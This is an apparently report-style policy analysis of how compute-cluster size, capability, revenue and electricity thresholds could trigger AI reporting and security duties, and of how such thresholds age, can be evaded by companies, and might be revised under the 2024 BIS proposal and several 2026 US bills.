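The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10^20 OP/s, twice the threshold in the 2024 proposal. All the American systems in the dataset together had 9.1 × 10^20 OP/s. Excluding Colossus, that is enough for at most seven clusters at the 2024 threshold, or about 70 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

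Most clusters are not exactly at a threshold, so the real numbers in the dataset must be lower. But Pilz and colleagues estimate that each country's true capacity is five to ten times what they recorded. If the number of clusters grows by the same factor, the United States could have had at most 45 to 90 above the 2024 threshold and 460 to 920 with at least 10,000 H100s. Even at these generous limits, either threshold would probably have affected a manageable number of sites in early 2025. Many sites would also have had the same owners, which is consistent with BIS's estimate of no more than 15 companies.

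The dataset is much less useful for a threshold of 1,000 H100s. It included a new system only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s. A government that adopted Matheny's example would therefore start without a good idea of how many owners had to report. It could find out with a one-time survey before making the duty permanent.

Companies owned about 80% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are based on ownership and location, but cloud customers elsewhere can use many of the systems.

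The leading systems became 2.5 times as fast each year because owners used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware costs and power needs both roughly doubled each year. An owner who kept up with this trend would take longer to reach a threshold based on the number of chips than one based on speed.

More recent production figures suggest that the number of large clusters has risen sharply. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. At 16-bit speeds, those chips would have about 17 times the computing power of all the American systems in the 2025 dataset. They could supply up to 155 clusters at the 2024 threshold. The actual number will be smaller, because many chips go abroad and some clusters are much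 larger than the threshold.

Pilz and colleagues also compared the speeds of clusters with the speeds that reported training runs required. They estimated the required speed by dividing each run's total operations by its duration and assuming that the chips worked at 40% of their top speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest runs required. A tenth of Colossus's 8-bit speed is about 4 × 10^19 OP/s, less than half of the 2024 threshold. A developer could therefore have trained one of the leading models of early 2025 on a cluster that the proposed rule did not cover.

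### Is computing a good guide to risk?

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks the government should not rely on computing thresholds at all. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argue that some models trained with a great deal of computing may be harmless, while better-designed models trained with less could be more dangerous. The center wanted BIS to base reporting on models' performance and to revise the standard as AI changed. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, which like BIS was part of the Commerce Department, had already drafted guidelines that assessed models by their capabilities.

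Heim and Koessler concede that training computation is a "very crude proxy" for risk and may become a worse one. More computing usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier, but neither relationship is exact. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Supporters of a threshold on training compute defend it because regulators can use it early and with little effort. A developer can estimate a run's total operations before starting, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the code or data. Testing a model's capabilities is harder and has to wait until the model exists. Supporters therefore recommend using the threshold as an initial filter. Models above it would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. A developer that takes precautions during training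 should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

Other regulators also use thresholds for screening. The Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. This check isn't meant to measure the harm by itself, and the agency studies the site thoroughly only if the contaminant exceeds that concentration.

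For training runs, the disagreement is mostly about what happens after the filter. The center is right that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous model, and Heim and Koessler would respond by lowering the threshold or combining it with other measures. Specialized biology models are a harder case because they generally need about a hundredth as much computing as general-purpose ones, which would reduce the 16,200 H100s in the earlier calculation to about 160. A rule for clusters of that size would cover many owners who have nothing to do with biology. Heim and Koessler doubt that computing thresholds suit specialized biological tools, because training data quality matters much more for them.

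The Center for Data Innovation's alternative doesn't work for clusters, because a new building has no model to test. The center also worried that open-source projects, in which many volunteers may contribute to a model, could not say who owned the model's weights. That is a difficulty with reporting models, but not with reporting clusters, because someone always legally owns the chips and pays the electricity bill. The center itself accepted that collecting data on the industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

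The defense of computing thresholds doesn't fully apply to clusters either. Heim and Koessler, who wrote about training runs, noted that a cluster threshold differs because it applies to "the mere possession" of equipment. A large training run produces a model, whereas a large cluster may never do so. A cluster's size is therefore a good reason to ask the owner a few questions but, on its own, a poor reason to impose expensive safeguards. Heim and Koessler make an exception for customer checks by cloud companies, as long as the threshold is high enough to affect only a few large providers.

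### Universities, laboratories and machines not used for AI

A low threshold can easily cover academic researchers. The draft treaty counts chips in the same place as one cluster, and its examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. If three research groups in a university department each bought one such server, the department would have 24 H100s and need a monitored facility, even if the groups never worked together.

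Gaming hardware could count too, because the draft includes chips that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Judging by Nvidia's published speeds, 48 of its RTX 4090 gaming cards have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so the draft, read literally, would cover a large gaming café. Negotiators would presumably fix this, but someone determined to evade the rules could exploit any exception.

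A threshold of 1,000 H100s would exclude individual departments but might include some shared university machines. At 10,000, most of the public owners covered would be national laboratories. The largest public system that Pilz and colleagues identified was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists use it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It had 22% of the performance of Colossus, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. That is more than four times Alstott's example but below the 2024 threshold, even when performance is measured using 8-bit numbers.

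The Energy Department owns El Capitan, so the government would learn almost nothing new from a report to BIS. Congress could exempt federal machines and have the departments exchange a short list of them. Exempting universities would be riskier, because a company could pay for a cluster on a campus and use most of it. A short form would be a better way to limit the burden on universities, since they already know the location, size and ownership of their machines.

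Scientific computing also raises the question of which chips to count. For chips not already on Epoch AI's list of AI hardware, Pilz and colleagues look for short number formats, circuits that multiply grids of numbers, fast memory and past use in training a notable model. Some machines are still hard to classify. China's Sunway OceanLight has more than 100,000 processors that mainly do general-purpose work but can handle 16-bit numbers. The researchers included it after some hesitation. They could explain the decision in a footnote, but an American owner of a similar machine would risk a penalty for guessing wrong.

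The simplest solution for a register is to count every chip that can do fast 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and ask the owner what the cluster is mainly for. A weather center would then spend a few hours on a form. If registration also brought costly security requirements, the center would have a good argument for an exemption, and officials would have to verify that it used the cluster mainly for weather forecasting.

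### Building just below the line

Some owners would probably keep their clusters just under any threshold. France, for example, has an unusually large number of companies with 49 employees because many of its labor rules start at 50. How many cluster owners would do the same depends on what they would avoid by staying under the threshold.

Owners have little reason to keep a cluster below the threshold just to avoid registering it. At $100 an hour, the 330 to 1,000 hours of work a year implied by BIS's 2024 estimate would cost a company $33,000 to $100,000, the price of one to three H100s. A company that wanted 120,000 chips would not give up 20,000 of them to save that much, although it might do so if it badly wanted to keep the cluster secret.

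If security duties cost $50 million a year, they would cost $250 million over a cluster's five-year life. A company whose plans exceeded the threshold by 5,000 chips would have to make $50,000 in profit on each extra chip to cover that cost. Many companies would build only up to the threshold instead.

A threshold on cluster size is easier to evade than one on training runs, because an owner can split a cluster without giving up any chips. A developer who cuts back on computing for a training run ends up with a less capable model, which is why Heim and Koessler argue that computing thresholds are hard to evade. Suppose a company divides 120,000 H100s into two clusters of 60,000, with a connection slow enough to keep them legally separate under the 2024 proposal. Either half could perform 10^26 operations in 49 days, compared with 24 days for the whole, so the company would avoid registering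 its clusters by accepting a delay of less than a month.

A regulator could prevent this by counting all the chips that a company and its affiliates own in the country. The total would be a weaker measure of what could be trained at any one site, so the company would still have to list its sites separately. Alternatively, the regulator could set the threshold for registration well below the threshold for expensive duties. If owners had to register at 10,000 H100s and meet a security standard at 100,000, officials could see that a company had stopped at 99,000 or built two neighboring clusters of 60,000, and could ask why.

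A sudden jump in cost at a threshold makes evasion more attractive, and the withdrawn export draft might have created a large one. Tom's Hardware reported that recent deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. If the Commerce Department had applied the same terms to orders of 200,000 chips or more, a buyer could have halved its total bill by ordering 199,000. Applying the investment requirement only to the chips above the threshold would have removed most of that incentive.

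## Keeping the threshold up to date, and other triggers

A threshold that suits the industry when a rule takes effect can be badly wrong three years later. As companies build larger clusters, more of them exceed a fixed threshold. Better training methods also let developers train a given model on a cluster below the threshold. Raising the threshold limits how many owners the rule covers but makes it easier to miss a dangerous model, and lowering it has the opposite effects.

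### How a fixed number ages

Between 2019 and 2025 the leading clusters became about 2.5 times as fast each year. If that continues, a threshold set at the leader's speed today will be at 40% of the leader's speed after one year and 16% after two. After three years:

1 ÷ 2.5³ = 1 ÷ 15.6 ≈ one-sixteenth of the leader's speed

Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10^20 OP/s. On this trend, the leading cluster in March 2028 would have a speed of about 3.1 × 10^21 OP/s, equivalent to 3.2 million H100s. The cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal, which was half the speed of Colossus, would then be about one-thirtieth of the leading cluster's speed. Growth could be slower, because a cluster that size would need roughly eight times as much electricity as Colossus. But even if the leading cluster's speed grew only 1.5-fold a year, a threshold set at that speed would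 be 30% of the leading speed three years later.

How fast a threshold ages depends on its unit, because speed, chip numbers, power and cost have grown at different rates.

| Fixed unit | Yearly growth of the leading clusters | Threshold after three years, if set at the leader | Speed of a cluster exactly at the threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | One-quarter of the leader | About 4 times as fast as at the start |
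| Electricity | About 2-fold | One-eighth | About 2 times as fast |
| Hardware cost | About 2-fold | One-eighth | About 2 times as fast |
| Speed (OP/s) | 2.5-fold | One-sixteenth | The same |

A threshold based on chip count keeps up with the leader best, but an owner just below it in 2028 could have about four times as much computing power as one just below it in 2025. A threshold in OP/s avoids this problem, but it covers new owners much faster.

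Thresholds for training runs have the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, including 81 trained with more than 10^26. It also projects that the number added each year will keep growing. An article on JD Supra cites another projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An agency that could thoroughly examine five models a year would have to choose them from dozens.

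### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, combining many tests into one scale that ranks both the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty. It does this because the leading models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Its estimates of algorithmic improvement are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

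The range matters a great deal for a cluster threshold. In the previous section's calculation, a developer needed about 16,200 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 180 days. Three years later, the number of H100s needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would be:

- about 2,700 if the computing required halves every 14 months
- about 700 if it halves every 8 months
- about 110 if it halves every 5 months

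An agency that wanted to keep covering every cluster able to train that model would have to choose among these numbers. A threshold of 2,700 would apply mostly to companies and large laboratories, while a threshold of 110 would apply to university departments.

The agency would not always have to lower the threshold. If the register is meant for early warning, its threshold can stay near the size of the largest clusters, since new abilities usually appear on those first. The threshold would have to be lower if the aim is to keep a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, from people who would misuse it.

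### More computing after the first training run

Developers now spend much more of their computing on reinforcement learning and on running models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. It reasoned that OpenAI had gained more from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large initial training run. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, but a threshold on training computing set just below the amount used for GPT-4.5 could have missed GPT-5.

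Running a model for longer can also make it more useful without further training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognize a correct answer, 50 attempts will produce one about 92% of the time. Those attempts use 50 times as much computing as a single attempt, but they don't change the model's training total.

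A cluster threshold deals with this better than a threshold on training runs because it applies to the machines whatever they are doing. It can still miss a serving fleet made up of many small clusters.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made one of the best-known cases against computing thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She concluded that hard-coded thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

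*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways to make a model more capable with little or no additional training computing. One is to use more computing when running the model, as in the example of the 50 attempts. Another is distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. The third is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about a month.

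Hooker's objection applies most strongly to thresholds nobody can change. If an agency revises the threshold every year, a changing relationship between computing and risk is a reason to revise it well. Heim and Koessler also think arguing over whether capability thresholds are better than computing thresholds is misguided. They see capability thresholds as a supplement that may become more important, and expect computing thresholds to remain useful.

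Fine-tuning and distillation are harder objections to answer. A cluster threshold low enough to catch someone fine-tuning a published model on 200 chips would also cover universities. Defenders can reply that the original model was usually trained on a large cluster, where a government could address the danger before the developer publishes the weights. That works only if the law gives officials some power over publication, which a register of clusters does not.

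Hooker's critique is therefore much more damaging to a threshold that triggers expensive security requirements or a ban than to one that triggers a short reporting form.

### Letting an agency revise the number

Congress or the president can let an agency change the threshold, as Executive Order 14110 did in 2023. An agency can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but it has to collect that evidence, propose a change and review public comments. More than ten months after the order, BIS proposed a rule that kept the order's thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 operations for training a model. At the usual rate of growth, the leading clusters would have more than doubled in speed by then.

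A House bill of July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give this power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it also has thresholds for revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review all these thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If reviews came only every two years, a change could take effect two and a half years after the previous review, not counting the time needed to write the rule. The leading clusters would grow about tenfold in that time.

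The bill also allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds, not to lower them. Yet it requires the office to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If developers learned to produce a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

The restriction would assure small companies that no official could extend the law to them by rule. It also affects the risk of capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Large developers would have a lasting reason to lobby the agency for a higher threshold, while the agency would have no power to grant a lower one to those who wanted it.

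Lawmakers can keep the power for themselves and ask an agency only for advice. California's law on frontier AI, as published by Counsel Stack, has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that was the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, would similarly have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation send Congress recommendations each year from January 2028. The draft would also authorize $300 million for the center over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

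That money could pay for good advice, but Congress would still have to pass a law to change the threshold. That requirement makes the threshold more predictable from year to year but very slow to change.

### Indexing

A law could instead contain a formula that changes the threshold automatically, much as the tax code adjusts income brackets for inflation. This approach is fast and predictable, and companies can lobby over the formula only once, when Congress writes it.

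The two main reasons for changing the threshold would move it in opposite directions. A threshold in OP/s would have to rise roughly 2.5-fold a year to keep covering about the same number of clusters. If the computing required to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year to keep covering the clusters that can train one. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 350.

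An index can also go wrong if the trend changes. Suppose Congress set a threshold at the speed of the largest cluster and raised it 2.5-fold a year, but the speed of the leading clusters grew only 1.5-fold a year. After three years the threshold would be 4.6 times the speed of the largest cluster, so the rule would not cover any clusters.

Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising measure. It adjusts the number of operations in a training run for improvements in algorithms since a base year. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 operations with methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, the run would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed a threshold of 10^26. But someone has to choose the adjustment, and developers and regulators would have a lot of room to disagree. Based on estimates from 2024, the right factor after three years could be anywhere from 6 to almost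 150. A common scale of ability like the one Ho and colleagues built could narrow the range, though developers might then train their models to do badly on the tests it is based on.

### A threshold relative to the largest clusters

A relative rule could cover the 20 largest clusters in the country, or every cluster at least 10% as fast as the fastest one. It adjusts to actual growth, so it can't drift away from the industry as an index can.

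An owner can't tell whether its cluster is among the 20 largest without knowing the size of everyone else's, and neither can the government unless it already has a register that includes smaller clusters. The government could solve this by publishing a size threshold each January, based on the largest cluster reported the year before. Owners would then know whether their clusters met the threshold for that year, but a company planning a building for 2029 would have to guess what the threshold would be.

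A relative rule is hard for industry to capture, because a company can lower its rank only by building less than its competitors. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores absolute danger. If the threshold is 10% of the leading cluster's speed and that speed grows 2.5-fold a year, a cluster as fast as today's leader would fall below the threshold in less than three years, even though it could then train a better model than the leader can today.

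### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes Congress revisit the threshold. The transparency rules in the Great American AI Act draft would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law in late 2026, Congress would have received the center's recommendations twice before the rules expired.

But Congress might extend the rule for short periods, as it has done with the Defense Production Act, and leave an outdated threshold in place. The rule could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute over spending, and opponents would only have to block a renewal to end it. The FRONTIER Act appears to have dropped the idea of an expiry date, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office doesn't list one.

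Congress could use expiry more carefully by letting only the threshold lapse while the duty to report continues. For example, the threshold could fall by half every two years unless the agency published a reason to keep or raise it. Delay would then no longer favor the companies with the largest clusters.

### Separate thresholds for separate duties

If registration has a lower threshold than strict security, as in the previous section's example, the two thresholds can also change differently. The registration threshold could stay fixed for years, while the security threshold could track the size of the leading clusters. An agency could also apply the strict security rules to smaller clusters that turned out to hold dangerous models.

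This arrangement would also supply the information that the other methods lack. The register would show officials how many clusters had reached each size and how large the largest was, so they could set the higher threshold from real data. Officials would have to defend more thresholds against lobbying by companies, but a mistake in any one of them would do less harm than a mistake in a single threshold that triggered every duty. The approach works best if an agency can revise the thresholds for the expensive duties and Congress rarely has to change the one for registration.

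### Triggers in the 2026 bills

Several 2026 bills use triggers other than cluster size. Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, bases its trigger on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act combines training operations with a developer's revenue and spending. Warner's S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, bases its trigger on electricity. The table applies these triggers to five hypothetical cases and compares them with a rule for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

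| Case | More than 10,000 H100s | Capability (S.5061) | "Large" developer (FRONTIER Act) | 25 megawatts (S.5054) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company owns 100,000 H100s and trains no models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A start-up with no revenue rents 30,000 H100s in one building for a year and releases a leading model | Only the cloud company | Covered | Not covered | Only the data center's operator |
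| A small group fine-tunes a published model on 200 H100s until it can help design pathogens, then releases it | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An established developer with 100,000 H100s in one building uses its best model only internally | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A web-hosting company runs a 40-megawatt data center without AI chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

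None of these bills seemed likely to become law soon. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the act's lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will expire.

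### Capability

S.5061 covers any model, or system of several models, that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition has no number, so faster chips and better algorithms can't make it outdated. It would cover the small group's pathogen model, which no practical chip-count threshold could do.

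The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to decide what counts as a high level. The board would develop a process for testing models and reassess it periodically, so it would in effect be responsible for keeping a threshold current. The bill sets no interval for the reassessments and no deadline for the first tests. NIST would have to open a registry of models within 90 days of enactment, but the board would not have to first meet until day 120. Developers might therefore have to decide whether to register a model before anyone had defined the standard.

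The words "could be modified" make the definition broader than it looks. Because fine-tuning is cheap, a developer can seldom rule out that someone could make its model good at a dangerous task. The bill lets companies contest the need to register and lets NIST remove a model from the registry, so what the definition means in practice would probably be settled through a series of disputes, which are far less common when the trigger is a chip count.

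The board is also at higher risk of capture than a formula. Its members would include officials, independent experts and experts affiliated with AI companies, and they would decide by majority vote. They would have to disclose their financial ties and could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit." But a definition of dangerous capability affects every leading developer, so applying this rule strictly would exclude the industry experts from the board's most important decisions, while applying it loosely would let them help decide which of their own companies' models the law covers.

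Both main duties in S.5061, registering a model and giving the National Security Agency access to it, depend on a company introducing the model into commerce. A company that used a model only for its own research could argue that it had not done so. With a cluster threshold, the government would at least know that the company had the machines, even before there was a model to test.

### Revenue and spending

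The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, applied its heaviest duties to any "large frontier developer", defined as a company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. California's law uses the same revenue figure. A company already knows its revenue, and the revenue test protects small firms that can't afford auditors.

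But an AI developer may spend billions of dollars before it has much revenue. Under the draft, a company with less than $50 million in revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer, whatever it had trained. The draft would also have given a carmaker with huge revenue and one large model the same duties as a leading AI laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act replaces the $500 million test with two higher tiers that also count spending on AI development. Both use totals for the past 36 months:

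- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. It has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Under Secretary.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It also has to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

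At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 19,000 H100s for three years, so the large tier roughly matches a cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in half a year. For developers that rent, spending is a better guide than a chip count because it covers computing from different cloud companies. However, it also includes salaries and testing, and the same money buys more computing every year.

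The start-up in the table would pay about $530 million for its chips but have only the lightest duties, such as publishing a report on its model and reporting serious incidents. Even if it spent $5 billion, it would stay in that tier as long as its three-year revenue was $50 million or less. Congress could fix this by applying the heavier duties to companies with either high revenue or high spending, instead of requiring both.

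A cloud company that trains no large models is outside these tiers no matter how much it earns. The bill would create a register of developers, which officials could not use to find clusters.

### Electricity

S.5054 covers data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, that is enough for about 16,700 H100s. This is close to the 16,200 needed to perform 10^26 operations in 180 days, although Warner presumably chose the threshold because of concerns about electricity costs. Other 2026 bills have similar thresholds. The *GRID Act* (2026) uses 20 megawatts and includes companies that plan to own or run a data center within five years. A bill published by GovInfo uses a peak demand of 25 megawatts.

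Power is easy to measure, and utilities keep their own records of it. S.5054 would let the government request information directly from utilities, which could answer despite confidentiality agreements. An operator would have to send its first estimates 180 days before opening a new site. It could be fined up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and up to $100,000 for doing so knowingly. These rules would reveal a large site that a chip register had missed, including a building where each of many tenants owned too few chips to register.

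The reports would cover water, electricity, backup power and the distance between buildings and property lines, but not chips or customers. Officials could still estimate the largest cluster a site could hold, because operators would have to report their peak demand and their power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. At a site with a peak of 25 megawatts and a ratio of 1.2, about 20.8 megawatts would reach the machines. That could run up to 16,300 H100s at 1.275 kilowatts per chip before cooling, but a web-hosting company with no H100s could file the same report.

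A tax provision elsewhere in the bill does depend on AI use. It would deny a fast write-off to data centers that have at least one graphics processor and use at least 20% of the facility for AI, unless they meet a green-building standard. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%. An owner could get very different figures by measuring floor space, electricity or hours of use, and would have a financial reason to choose the lowest.

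A power threshold also depends on what counts as one site. S.5054 uses a 2007 energy law's definition, under which a data center can be a free-standing building or part of a larger one. A company with six 20-megawatt halls on one campus might argue that none of them reached 25 megawatts, although together they could run about 80,000 H100s. Under the 2024 proposal's definition, halls connected by fast links would have counted as one cluster.
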